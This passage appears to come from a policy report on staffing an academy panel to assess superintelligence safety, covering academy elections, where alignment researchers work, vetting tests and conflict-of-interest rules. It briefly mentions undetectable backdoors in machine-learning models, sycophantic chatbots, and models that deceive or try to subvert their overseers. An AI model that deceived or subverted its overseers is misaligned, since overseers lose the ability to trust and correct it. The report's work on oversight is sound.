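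Two others have relevant work. Bartlett studies when a model trained on a limited set of examples will perform well on new ones, which is close to the panel's question about extending results from weaker models to stronger ones. Jurafsky, a linguist, has co-written research on sycophancy, a modest but well-documented alignment failure in which chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear.

The class is much stronger in statistics and could, on its own, supply all the statisticians the panel needs. IMS (2026), the professional society for mathematical statistics, counted six of its members or fellows among those elected, including one international member. The six include Bartlett, Fan and Andrew Gelman, who has written widely on how researchers fool themselves with weak evidence.

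The gap between achievement and election differed greatly for two members of the class. Moler wrote the first version of the mathematical software MATLAB in the 1970s and joined the academy about half a century later. Jumper's main work on proteins dates from around 2020. The academy can evidently move fast when an achievement is spectacular and others have already recognized it, but Jumper's recognition included a Nobel Prize 18 months before his election, and alignment has no prize of that standing.

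### Engineers, Royal Society Fellows and Chinese academicians

The National Academy of Engineering looks more promising because it elects many more people from companies. In 2015 its council decided that half of the new US members should come from business and industry, starting with the 2016 election. The academy's president defended the quota in its *In This Issue*, noting that 76% of engineers work in industry and only 7% in academia. The membership criteria also include engineering practice and leading major projects, so a candidate does not need a long list of papers.

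The National Academy of Engineering says it had 2,454 US members after its 2025 election, and it elected another 130 in February 2026. The 2026 election also brought in Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Hassabis knows how a company builds frontier models, but on the panel he would be judging his own company or its competitors. That conflict of interest is a matter for the screening of panellists.

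The National Academy of Engineering's *Class of 2025 Members and International Members* (2025) gives a one-sentence reason for each election. Of the 129 new US members, the first 67 alphabetically include six whose primary section is computer science and engineering. All six come from companies, including Apple, Microsoft, YouTube and Amazon. The academy elected them for work in areas such as speech technology, wireless networks and cloud computing. None of the 67 citations mentions the safety or control of AI systems. An industry quota evidently brings in people who have built very large systems, but it does not guarantee that any of them has studied how an AI system might deceive its operators.

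The engineering academy could probably fill the panel's places for safety engineers several times over. Its members include people who have spent their careers studying what happens when something fails. Thea Feyereisen of Honeywell was elected for cockpit innovations that include a system to warn pilots when they may overrun a runway, and Jessica Bian for work on measuring the reliability of power systems.

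The Royal Society has also become more open to industry. It has raised the yearly maximum for Applied and Innovation Fellows, who put science to practical use, from 10 to 20, and the maximum for all Fellows and Foreign Members together from 62 to 109. In May 2023 the society still elected only 59 Fellows from more than 660 candidates, or about one in eleven. But its citizenship rules are wider than the American ones, since Commonwealth and Irish citizens can also become Fellows, and several important alignment groups are in Britain.

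The two Chinese academies hold elections every two years, so researchers in a new field have half as many chances to be elected as they would with annual elections. Evidence from biomedicine suggests that the Chinese academies elect people at about the same age as the American academy does, although computing may differ. At least one prominent member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, works on AI risk.

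### Elected members who work on AI risk

Yao is one of a small group of elected scientists who know the subject well. The table lists six of them, each with the competence that fits them most closely. Other members have also done related work.

| Member | Academy and year of election | Closest competence |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Royal Society, 1998; US National Academy of Engineering, 2016 | Training models |
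| Yoshua Bengio | Royal Society, 2020; US National Academy of Sciences, 2025 | Training models, alignment theory |
| Stuart Russell | Royal Society, 2025 | Alignment theory |
| Andrew Yao | US National Academy of Sciences, 1998; Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2017 | Theory of computing, security |
| Shafi Goldwasser | US National Academy of Sciences, 2004 | Security |
| Marta Kwiatkowska | Royal Society, 2019 | Safety engineering for AI |

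Russell is the clearest example of an elected member who now works mainly on alignment. He has developed a theory in which an AI system is uncertain about what people want and must learn it from their behaviour, which gives the system a reason to accept correction. Bengio now spends most of his time on AI safety and leads a nonprofit trying to build safer systems. The National Academy of Sciences lists him as an international member in *2025 NAS Election* (2025). Hinton helped invent the methods behind current models and left Google in 2023, partly to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

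Goldwasser and her colleagues showed that a dishonest supplier could hide a backdoor in a machine-learning model so well that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test would find it. A panel would want someone who can explain what this implies for a developer's claim to have tested a model thoroughly. Kwiatkowska develops methods for proving mathematically that a neural network will behave as required over a range of inputs, though such proofs are far easier for small networks than for frontier models.

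Together with members from statistics and safety engineering, these six could cover a good part of the competence table. They are weakest where the panel most needs recent practice. None of them works mainly on interpretability or on testing oversight schemes. Bengio and Hinton understand training as well as anyone, but evaluating the newest models is a separate skill, and most of the people who practise it every week are much younger. The academies would struggle to find two members with each of these competences, let alone two who were free to serve.

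The six also belong to different academies. Only Goldwasser is a full member of the National Academy of Sciences. Bengio and Yao are international members, Yao because the academy's bylaws changed his status when he gave up US citizenship. A panel could invite all six, but an academy that invited Russell from the Royal Society would be going outside its own membership.

They would not be neutral either, since Hinton, Bengio and Russell all signed the Statement. But the academy also has prominent sceptics. Its 2025 class included Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has long criticised inflated predictions about AI, and Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who argues that language models are better understood as a way of passing on human culture than as independent minds. It would therefore be easier to find members who disagree about superintelligence than members who could check the experiments.

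### How fast election could close the gap

An academy could respond by electing alignment researchers. Suppose the National Academy of Sciences chose five a year for four years:

5 × 4 = 20 new members

20 ÷ 2,705 ≈ 0.7% of today's active membership

A panel needs about eight specialists, not a representative membership. Twenty new members would be just enough if two in five were willing to serve and free of serious conflicts, even though 20 looks negligible as a share of the membership.

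Electing five alignment researchers each year would be the hard part. Five is 4% of the annual maximum of 120, but an average of six people from all of computing were elected in 2025 and 2026. Alignment researchers would therefore have to take most of the places that now go to other computer scientists, or the Council would have to give computing's class a larger allocation at the expense of other sciences.

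The academy has little room to add places without taking them from someone. Its active membership was 2,565 after the National Academy of Sciences' *2023 NAS Election* (2023) and 2,705 three years later. Over that period it elected 360 people but grew by only 140, so most new members in effect replaced people who had died or moved to emeritus status. The academy has raised its annual maximum before, from 60 in the 1990s to 120 now, and could do so again. But a general increase would be inefficient, because if computing kept its share, the academy would have to elect about 20 more people to add one from any part of computing.

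Electing new members with this expertise would also take years. The first section ballot for the April 2027 election went out in September 2026, and the deadline for special nominations by groups of members passed on 30 November. Someone who begins the ordinary process now could win election in April 2028 at the earliest, and the fourth group of five would arrive in April 2031. That might be soon enough if a government asks for the panel in the 2030s, but it would be too late if a developer wants to start building next year.

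Choosing the right 20 would be difficult too, since Baig and colleagues found that alignment researchers often disagree about which work is good. Finished work with a few years of results behind it should be easier to assess than the proposals in that study. But voters from other fields would probably rely on citations, job titles and fame, and fame in AI goes disproportionately to people at large companies.

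### Search committees, nominating groups and new sections

Academies already have several ways to find people whom the normal process overlooks. The simplest is a search committee, which members from one discipline in the computing section can form to find and rank candidates. The committee should preferably have at least six members, more than alignment has in the section. The section's chair can also appoint a temporary committee for candidates whom no existing group has considered, which would be an easy and sensible first step.

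Deliberate searching can change who gets elected. When the National Academy of Sciences elected a record number of women in 2021, its president at the time, Marcia McNutt, partly credited a "concerted effort" by the members, according to the academy. Card and colleagues estimate that between 2010 and 2019, women's odds of election in psychology and mathematics were about three times those of men with similar publications and citations. In economics, they were nearly seven times as high. The researchers caution that voters may have been allowing for the higher barriers women face in publishing, so the figures do not measure favouritism. But they suggest that an academy's members can substantially change who gets elected once they agree that there is a problem.

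Alignment researchers would be harder to help in this way. Many of the women the academies had overlooked had long records in leading journals, and members of their own sections could recognise their work. The Royal Society's two pilot search panels similarly look for candidates from under-represented groups, in astronomy and physics and in a field the society calls "patterns in populations", not for people from new areas of computing.

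The Council of the National Academy of Sciences can also appoint a temporary nominating group for candidates whom the sections might miss, and this group holds ballots just as a section does. If the Council appointed one for alignment, candidates would not have to compete against the rest of computing at the first stage. But the academy would have to fill the group with existing members, most of whom would be judging a field they had never worked in.

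Members can also form a voluntary nominating group by signing a petition, which sends a candidate straight to a class committee without a section ballot. A petition needs between 20 and 30 signatures, with no more than 12 from one section and no more than five from one institution. Each member can sign only one petition a year, so nominating five alignment researchers in one year would take at least 100 members, or nearly 4% of the active membership, at least 40 of them from outside computing. A determined organiser could do this, but it would take a campaign, and the candidates would still have to get through the later ballots.

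A new section would be the most lasting remedy but also the slowest. The academy created its section for computer and information sciences in about 2001, nearly 40 years after American universities opened their first computer science departments. Cohen reported on the expansion a year later in *New NAS Members Reflect Scope of Science Today*. A section also needs enough members to nominate and vote, so the academy would have to elect alignment researchers before it could create a section for them.

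Early-career programmes take even longer to affect the membership. The academy's Frontiers of Science meetings bring together younger scientists from different disciplines. The National Academy of Sciences (2026) reported that 13 of the 120 people elected in April 2026 had taken part, and that 387 former participants made up 11.8% of all members, including international ones. This does not show that the meetings helped anyone get elected, because the organisers pick people who already look likely to succeed. Two of the 13 had retired from their professorships before they were elected, and none is in the computing group counted above. Inviting alignment researchers would still be worthwhile, since they would meet future sponsors and the academy would get to know the field, but any effect on the membership would come in the 2040s.

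The quickest way to add alignment researchers to the membership is through the academy's leadership. The Council can act as a voluntary nominating group without the usual restrictions, so it could perhaps still put a few names before the class committees that meet by 1 March 2027. At the annual meeting, the president can also ask members to add people from the reserve list "on grounds of the general interests of the Academy", regardless of how many places their class has. In principle, a few researchers could become members within five months.

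A few would be useful beyond the panel, because they could sponsor others and tell their colleagues which outside researchers to trust. But an academy doesn't need to use these powers to staff one temporary panel, because it could appoint the same people to a study committee without giving them a lifelong honour.

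## Finding alignment researchers outside the academies

An academy that wants to appoint alignment researchers without electing them first has no professional register to search. Job titles are little help, since several AI companies call nearly all their researchers and engineers "members of technical staff". Starting with employers is easier.

### Where alignment researchers work

Some of the largest teams are at frontier developers. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in a yearly series, lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic alone, including teams for interpretability, control and alignment evaluations. Google DeepMind has teams for interpretability, loss of control and "amplified oversight", its name for scalable oversight. Other developers do less. Meta's safety staff mostly work within its capabilities research, and xAI's two teams focus, at least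 nominally, on misuse.

Much of the rest happens in nonprofits and small research organisations. METR measures what AI agents can do on their own, and Apollo Research tests models for deception. Redwood Research works on control, which means getting useful work out of a model safely even if it is trying to subvert its overseers. UK AISI is the largest government group. University groups, such as Russell's centre at Berkeley, tend to form around one professor. Arb Research also reports that academic safety research is growing in China, though English-language counts tend to miss it.

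Nobody knows exactly how many such researchers there are. *Safety Research & Resources*, an online overview of the field, reproduces a 2025 tally of about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety at 68 organisations. The tally covers organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety, and its staff numbers are estimates based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work. It leaves out people who do the same research without calling it AI safety, and its figures for large companies are mostly guesswork.

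According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson estimated that about 373 people work full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 staff. "Safety" has no definition here, so the total could include people who ban abusive accounts.

The tally lists 15 people at OpenAI, while Olson gives a figure of about 200. The table below groups the tally's entries by employer, leaving out one duplicate, and replaces its figures for the four developers with Olson's. All numbers are rounded.

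| Employer | 2025 tally | Share | With Olson's count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 90 | 15% | 380 | 42% |
| Nonprofits and small companies | 335 | 55% | 335 | 37% |
| Universities | 135 | 22% | 135 | 15% |
| Government institutes | 50 | 8% | 50 | 6% |

AI developers employ between a seventh and two fifths of the field, depending on who counts as a safety researcher. The share would be higher if alignment were defined broadly enough to include the routine work of adjusting models until they behave better. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents do this work "in some sense", most of them at the developers.

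Counting papers makes universities look much more important. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts 438 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from academic institutions and 255 from companies between January 2020 and March 2025. But it has no category for nonprofits, and companies do not publish everything they learn. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has estimated that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, a figure that *Safety Research & Resources* repeats. This estimate covers much besides alignment and is too vague to divide by employer.

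For a panel that needs about eight practising specialists, the differences between these totals matter less than how quickly any list goes out of date. 苗 (2026) describes the turnover at OpenAI in *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The company set up a team for aligning superintelligence in July 2023 and dissolved it in May 2024. It created a successor that September and dissolved it in February 2026. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems team, left in July 2026, the sixth senior safety figure to leave in two years. The contributor list in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is a useful directory of the field, but the employer it gives for Heidecke is now out of date.

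### Why so little of it happens in universities

Access to models is probably the main reason much alignment research happens at companies. An interpretability researcher needs a model's weights, and most frontier developers keep the weights of their best models secret. Outsiders can study open models, which are usually weaker, or pay to use a company's model, but then they see only its answers and not what happens inside it. Training experiments also need more computing power than most universities can afford. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) argues that companies have exclusive access to critical resources for AI research in general, so their work stays relevant even when they avoid peer-reviewed venues.

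Developers also pay far more than universities do, often partly in shares, which becomes a problem when an academy screens for conflicts of interest. They work faster too. A journal can easily take a year to publish a paper, and the model it describes may have been replaced twice by then.

Many alignment researchers therefore don't bother with journals. OpenAI publishes much of its safety work in system cards, the roughly 60-page reports that accompany new models. Others post preprints, or write for the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two websites where researchers and interested amateurs comment on each other's work. *Methodology*, the page that explains how Arb Research compiled its review, shows what a thorough search involves. The compilers went through preprints that mentioned AI alignment or AI safety, all the papers by about 120 researchers, every post on the Alignment Forum, and a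 year of Twitter. They collected more than 3,000 links, kept about 800, and asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew.

Even so, the compilers missed work that circulates only in private documents and chat groups, and they warn that leaving someone out is not strong evidence against that person. They also used AI models to sort the links, and a reader of the first version found apparently invented paper titles in one section. An academy could use the review to draw up a first list of names, but its staff would have to check the links themselves.

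### What happens to the usual signals

Publishing in system cards and forum posts weakens the evidence that academies normally use to judge a scientist. Dozens of people may work on a system card, and readers can't tell who designed the key experiment. A forum post can be as careful as a journal article or much less careful, and readers can't tell which from the venue.

Citations still carry some information, but they partly reflect where a researcher works. A researcher at Google DeepMind starts with a bigger audience than someone with the same result at a five-person nonprofit. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers* reports that papers funded by large technology companies have more citation impact than others and are more insular, drawing heavily on work from the same circle. The study covers AI conferences in general, so the effect in alignment could be larger or smaller.

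Employers' reputations can mislead more directly. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study of experts in AI safety and ethics, quotes one participant who objected to the common belief that "the AI labs have the best scientists, so they know what they're talking about". Several others doubted the rigour or neutrality of company research. Another participant thought that AI safety researchers are probably prejudiced against work from traditional academia. The academy may therefore value a professorship that counts for little among the researchers it is trying to assess.

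Searching by organisation mostly finds people who already belong to the AI safety community. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) builds part of its collection of AI safety papers from a list of 35 labs, including Anthropic, METR, Redwood Research and UK AISI, along with some individual authors. This is a practical way to study a literature, but an academy that recruited from such a list would miss an outside statistician who had found a serious flaw in the community's methods.

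### Who the specialists are

The typical specialist is early in their career. Nobody has published a reliable census of ages, but growth alone implies a lack of experience. The 2025 tally puts growth at 21% a year. If a field grows at that rate and nobody leaves, the share of its members who joined in the last n years is:

1 − 1/1.21ⁿ

For four years, the formula gives 53%, and only about 15% would have at least ten years' experience. Any departures would make the field less experienced than this. Some newcomers are senior people from other areas, so the formula is a better guide to time in alignment than to age.

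None of the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study had more than four years' experience in AI safety. Researchers in the field often have few formal qualifications too. Most programmes that train newcomers require neither a PhD nor earlier publications in machine learning, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were likely to finish such fellowships in 2026, several times the number in the whole technical field in the 2025 tally. Organisations have trouble finding enough experienced researchers to supervise them, and an academy would be asking for time from the same small group.

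Several of the most influential people in the field hold no academic post. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, does not have a university degree. Olah helped develop the idea that researchers can explain a neural network by identifying the features it represents and tracing how they connect. Much of this work appeared in Distill, an online journal Olah co-founded, and later on a company website.

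Neel Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind without having done a PhD. In 2025 the team reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a model's internal activity into recognisable features, and gave it lower priority. Nanda and many others had spent years working on it. A panel judging a developer's interpretability evidence would benefit from a member who has publicly scaled back work on a method after disappointing results.

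Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, set out the control approach there with Ryan Greenblatt and others in 2023. Arb Research now lists UK AISI, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations working on it. A method's adoption by competitors is arguably better evidence of its value than its developer's job title, though the competitors could all be making the same mistake.

An academy that sorted candidates by degree and rank would reject all three before reading their work. But most people without a PhD do not produce research like Chris Olah's, so the academy would have to judge candidates by their work. That is only worthwhile if the field has standards for recognising good work.

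### Is alignment mature enough to have experts?

Critics argue that alignment researchers' high opinion of each other is weak evidence of expertise, because they share funders and assumptions. The nonprofits do largely share funders. Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, probably supplies well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, and only about 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide distribute such money. The foundation paid for Arb Research's review. Under its old name, it also paid for the National Academies' 2025 study of machine learning, so the National Academies are not entirely separate from this funding network.

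A funder can narrow a field without giving orders, because researchers can usually guess which projects will get a grant, and young researchers have the most reason to care. Company and government staff don't depend on the foundation's grants, but many of them passed through the same fellowships and read the same forums as the researchers who do.

The other criticism is that people select themselves into alignment because they already believe the risk is high. Suppose 100 students out of 1,000 hold this belief, and 10% of them enter the field, compared with 1% of the rest. The field then gains 10 worried students and 9 others. Before reading any of the research, just over half of the newcomers are worried, compared with a tenth of all students. A later survey showing that most alignment specialists fear catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the research supports the fear.

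Defenders reply that people who build AI select themselves too, since someone who expected the technology to kill everyone would be less likely to take the job. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to leave the question to the builders, but it has limits because some builders are very worried. Arb Research collected public statements by the leaders of five large developers about the chance that AI leads to doom, and their estimates ranged from about 0% to 25%. Combining two biased groups also does not remove the bias, so the panel would have little reason to think that the truth lies halfway between them.

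Changes of mind should be more informative, such as those of Hinton and Bengio, who spent decades building the technology before they became prominent advocates of caution. But public changes of mind are also a biased sample, because people who become more worried tend to announce it, while those who become less worried may just move to another job.

A better defence of the field is that other people can now check its results. Believing in catastrophe may affect which experiments a researcher chooses, but it won't make a faulty one work when somebody else repeats it. Arb Research's review grew from about 200 links in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, although its compilers say they also looked harder. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot. The negative findings from Nanda's team are perhaps the most encouraging sign, because a field united only by shared belief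 would have had little reason to publish them.

Mainstream researchers have also joined in. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis of evidence for governments, which Bengio chaired. Of the 33 other listed writers, 18 gave a university or academic institute as their affiliation, 12 gave a nonprofit, think tank or similar organisation, and none gave a frontier developer, though several developers reviewed the draft. The contributors include Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, well known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology" and that talk of imminent superintelligence is misguided. The 24 senior advisers include Hinton, Russell and Yao, so academy members and young researchers from nonprofits have already worked on the same document.

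Public attention is much weaker evidence of maturity, because it reflects public concern rather than whether the field's methods work. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) describes how existential risk went from a "fringe obsession of Bay Area rationalists" to a subject that everyone seemed to be discussing. One cause was a post with 159 million views by Jacob Coxon, a young researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic.

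Alignment seems to have recognisable experts, at least on existing models, because others can notice when their findings are wrong. An academy should therefore give little weight to how likely candidates think catastrophe is, and much more to what they have demonstrated.

### Identifying candidates without relying on titles

An academy could do this in four stages, starting with nominations because they require few resources. It should ask several rival camps for nominations. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the US broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies. The academy might approach safety staff at developers, researchers who favour a halt, machine-learning professors who doubt that superintelligence is near, people who study AI's present harms, and security specialists.

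Each camp would name the ten people it thinks most likely to find a mistake in its work, including at least five from other camps. Anyone named by two or more rival camps would go on to the next stage. The academy could add experienced supervisors from the fellowships, whose projects and mentors are public. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* already collects this information for four programmes.

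Camps could trade nominations or name their weakest opponents. Even honest answers would favour people who are agreeable and well known online. The academy could keep nominations confidential and require each nominator to cite a specific piece of work and explain what is good about it. That would make empty praise harder, though a determined group could still coordinate.

In the second stage, each candidate would submit one or two results, with code, and an independent team would try to reproduce them. Candidates could game this by choosing safe, trivial results, so the academy should also ask what anyone learned from them. Company researchers would be at a disadvantage if their best work needed a private model. Their employer could let the independent team run the experiment on the company's computers, but the company would then control the conditions. When a result has 30 authors, an interviewer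 can ask the candidate which decisions they made and what went wrong, since people who did the work can usually answer at length.

Candidates would also give probabilities for events that the academy can check within months, such as whether a published finding will hold up on a newer model. Goldman's argument about track records makes this test especially attractive. The Brier score, a standard way to mark such forecasts, is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

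Forecasters who choose their own questions can get an excellent score by predicting only near-certainties, or by publicising only their successes. All candidates should therefore answer the same questions, before the results are known. Even then, an employee of a developer might already have seen the new model or be able to influence the result, so the academy would need to leave out questions about a candidate's own company.

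The last stage, and probably the most useful, is review tasks that resemble the panel's job. The academy would give candidates a safety report containing deliberate flaws, such as a test that leaked into the training data or a conclusion based on three of fifty runs. It could also supply a small model that an independent laboratory had trained to misbehave in a hidden way. Candidates would have a day or two to find the problems.

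If many people take the test, some mediocre reviewers will probably pass by luck. Suppose the report has ten flaws, the pass mark is eight, and a mediocre reviewer has a 50% chance of finding each flaw. That reviewer has about a 5.5% chance of passing, so if 200 such reviewers took the test, about 11 would pass, more than enough to fill every specialist seat. Requiring candidates to pass a second test, on a report with ten new flaws, would cut the expected number to 0.6. A reviewer with a 90% chance of finding each flaw would still pass both tests 86% of the time.

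Candidates could also cheat by getting an AI model to find the flaws, or by obtaining the report from someone who had already seen it. Supervising the test, using new material and asking candidates to defend their findings aloud would help. Bias in the test is harder to deal with, because whoever plants the flaws decides which mistakes count, and a test written by one camp would favour people who think the same way. Rival camps could each write part of the test and check the other parts for errors. Busy senior researchers might refuse to sit an exam, so the academy would have to pay them properly and keep the test short.

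## Screening outside experts for conflicts of interest and balance

Candidates who pass those review tasks have shown that they can find flaws in a safety report. It is harder to test whether they would point out the same flaws if their employer had written the report and most of their savings were in the employer's shares. US law requires an academy to ask about such ties before it appoints anyone to a committee that advises the federal government.

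### What the law requires

Congress added section 15 to the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1997. The current text, the U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences*, bars a federal agency from using advice from an academy committee it commissioned unless the academy followed certain steps in appointing the members. The academy must publish the names and short biographies of the people it intends to appoint and let the public comment, before the appointments if practicable. It must also require those people to report any relevant conflict of interest, meaning a financial or other tie that could bias their judgment or give others reason to suspect that it does.

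The academy then has to make its "best efforts" to meet three standards:

- No member has a relevant conflict, unless the academy promptly discloses it to the public and determines that it is unavoidable.
- The membership is fairly balanced for the task.
- The final report is the result of the academy's independent judgment.

The section does not define a conflict of interest, and it lets the academy decide which conflicts are unavoidable and what counts as fair balance. It also covers only studies under an agreement with a federal agency, so it would not cover a panel funded only by foundations. This may not matter much in practice, since the National Academies' *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003) applied the same standards to nearly all committees that wrote reports for sponsors, whoever the sponsor was.

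### The National Academies' current rules

That policy is now out of date. The National Academies' *Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence*, an index of the current rules, separates committees that write findings from those that plan workshops and those that oversee the institution. A superintelligence panel would write findings, so the rules applied here come from the *Confidential Conflict of Interest and Disclosure Form* that every prospective member of such a committee fills in. The National Academies revised the form on 28 January 2025.

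The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), dated two days later, defines a financial conflict in almost the same words. It is only a guide here because it covers oversight boards and expressly excludes committees that write findings. An oversight board member with a conflict can sit out a single decision, but a current financial conflict bars someone from a findings committee, with rare exceptions.

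Under the form, a candidate has a conflict of interest if the committee's work could "directly and predictably" affect their financial interests. These include shares, patents and business stakes held by the candidate or their spouse, domestic partner or dependent child, but not diversified funds or assets worth less than $15,000. A candidate also has a conflict if they currently work for an organisation with such an interest, consult for it for pay, sit on its board or act as its expert witness, however small the payment. Research funding from the organisation also counts, unless it awarded the money on merit and put no restrictions on the research or its publication.

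Ties that have ended do not disqualify anyone, but candidates must report those from the last five years. They must also report their own public statements on the committee's central question, including speeches and social media posts, and any ties to organisations that have taken a public position on it. The National Academies publish this information when they announce the committee and again in its report.

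### Six candidates

The table below applies the form to six people an academy might consider for the panel. It assumes that the panel's answer would decide whether frontier developers could build superintelligence, which would certainly affect what those companies are worth.

| Candidate | Current financial conflict? | What the academy would disclose | Could they serve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher at a frontier developer, with shares | Yes, from both the job and the shares | The conflict | Only with an unavoidable-conflict finding |
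| Researcher who left a developer last year and kept shares | Yes, if the shares are worth $15,000 or more | The former job and any conflict | Yes, after selling the shares |
| Evaluator at a nonprofit with developer contracts | Probably, if the evaluator is also a paid consultant to a developer; otherwise arguable | Ties to developers | Depends on the contracts |
| Professor with a grant from a philanthropy that backs AI safety | Usually not | Perhaps nothing about the grant | Yes |
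| Signatory of the *Statement on Superintelligence* | No | The signature | Yes, but it matters for balance |
| Academy fellow who leads an AI company | Yes, from the job and usually the shares | The conflict | Only with an unavoidable-conflict finding |

The shares may create a greater conflict of interest for the researcher who left last year than the former job does. If the panel's approval raised a developer's share price by a fifth, someone with $15,000 of shares would gain $3,000, and someone with $2 million would gain $400,000. The smaller gain is unlikely to change a scientist's view of an interpretability experiment, but one that could pay off a mortgage might.

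The nonprofit evaluator is the hardest case. A candidate who is personally paid to consult for a developer has a clear conflict. If only the candidate's employer has contracts, it depends on whether the panel's answer would directly and predictably change the employer's income. Approval might bring more testing work, but so might a rejection if the developer tried again. Some evaluators may work unpaid in exchange for early access to a model. The form treats unpaid advice as something to disclose, not as a conflict, although a developer could withdraw that access from an evaluator who embarrassed it. If the evaluator had tested the same system before joining the panel, they would be reviewing their own work. Under the 2003 policy, that was a conflict. The 2025 form has no question about such prior testing, but an academy would be unwise to ignore it.

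The professor passes the screening most easily, which is a weakness in the rules. A foundation seldom has a financial interest in the panel's answer, unless it holds shares in a developer. An unrestricted merit grant is also exempt from the disclosure rule for organisations that have taken a public position. Most of the panel's specialists from universities and nonprofits could therefore depend on one funder, Coefficient Giving, without the report having to mention it. The form ends with a general question about anything else that could affect public confidence in the committee. An academy should use that question to get the grants disclosed.

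Anyone who signed the Statement took a public position, which the National Academies treat as a possible source of bias. The 2003 policy was stricter with people who had a direct duty to defend such a position, such as the current president of a society that had adopted it. By that standard, a director of the Future of Life Institute would raise a much more serious concern than a professor who signed.

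Election to an academy does not exempt an expert from conflict-of-interest screening. Demis Hassabis would have the same kind of conflict as any other Google DeepMind employee, and presumably a larger one. But senior people from technology companies have served on National Academies committees. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and an elected member of the National Academy of Engineering, helped write the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025). Of the other nine committee members, one worked for the payroll company ADP and another for the bank J.P. Morgan Chase. The report disclosed an unavoidable conflict of interest on the committee.

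The rules would also apply to some members who have never worked in AI. A retired chemist with $20,000 of shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, has a financial interest in the panel's answer. The same amount in a broad index fund would not count, even if Alphabet were one of the fund's largest holdings.

### What a stock market listing would change

Fortune reported that Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. Employees of a private company often cannot sell shares when they like, because they may need the company's permission or have to wait for it to arrange a sale. A former employee could therefore be willing to sell but unable to, and an academy could reasonably call the resulting conflict unavoidable.

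Once the shares trade publicly, this excuse mostly disappears. Companies usually bar their staff from selling for some months after a listing, but a former employee can then sell in an afternoon. The market price would also show whether a holding is worth more than $15,000, which can only be estimated while the company is private. The academy would then have little reason to appoint anyone who kept their shares.

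If Anthropic listed its shares, more academics would own them, perhaps without thinking they had any connection to the company. Panel members would also know the draft conclusions months before anyone else, and those conclusions could move the share price. The 2003 policy treated the use of confidential committee information for personal gain as a conflict of interest. A superintelligence panel would need at least that rule, and probably a ban on members trading shares in any AI company until the report is out.

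### How the National Academies use the exception

The National Academies have a precedent for appointing an AI expert from industry. Jianying Hu led IBM's research on AI for healthcare while serving on the committee that wrote *Toward Equitable Innovation in Health and Medicine* (2023). The National Academies determined that Hu's IBM posts created a conflict of interest, but found the conflict unavoidable and appointed Hu anyway. Three other members received the same finding, including an executive at Verily, a health company owned by Alphabet.

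In its published explanation, the National Academies reasoned that the committee needed the person's experience and expertise, that no one available had equivalent experience and expertise without a conflict, and that the conflict was therefore unavoidable. The same short paragraph covers all four members. It does not include how many other people the National Academies considered or why they were unsuitable, so readers have to trust that it could not find an equivalent person without a conflict.

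More recent findings give more detail. The National Academies' *Aligning Investments in Therapeutic Development with Therapeutic Need* (2025) explains separately what each of three committee members contributed. One finding is that the committee had to include somebody with "current expertise and experience" in how large drug companies make strategic investments. This is clearer, but it depends mostly on the word "current", because almost anyone with current inside knowledge of a drug company's investments is likely to have a financial tie to one.

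If an academy decided that the panel must include someone with current experience of training a frontier model, nearly every qualified person would work for a developer, and the conflict of interest would be unavoidable by definition. But if it asked instead for someone who had trained a large model within the past two years, former employees would also qualify. The academy should therefore have to justify how it defined the expertise as well as how it searched for candidates. It should also publish how many people without conflicts it approached and why they could not do the job.

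Hu's case is a fairly weak precedent for a superintelligence panel. The committee was developing a general framework for new health technology, and IBM's future did not depend on it. An employee of a frontier developer, however, would help decide whether the company could build the product it exists to build.

### The crops and drug-waste committees

The exception is supposed to make conflicts public, but critics found that two committees had many ties to industry that the National Academies had not mentioned in their reports.

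Krimsky and Schwab (2017), in *Conflicts of interest among committee members*, examined the 20 people who wrote a 2016 report on genetically engineered crops. They searched published papers, CVs and the US patent database for ties going back to 2012. Six of the 20 had at least one financial conflict. Five had research funding from companies and five had patents or patent applications, so four had both. All these interests favoured genetic engineering. The report stated that the committee had found no conflicts among its members.

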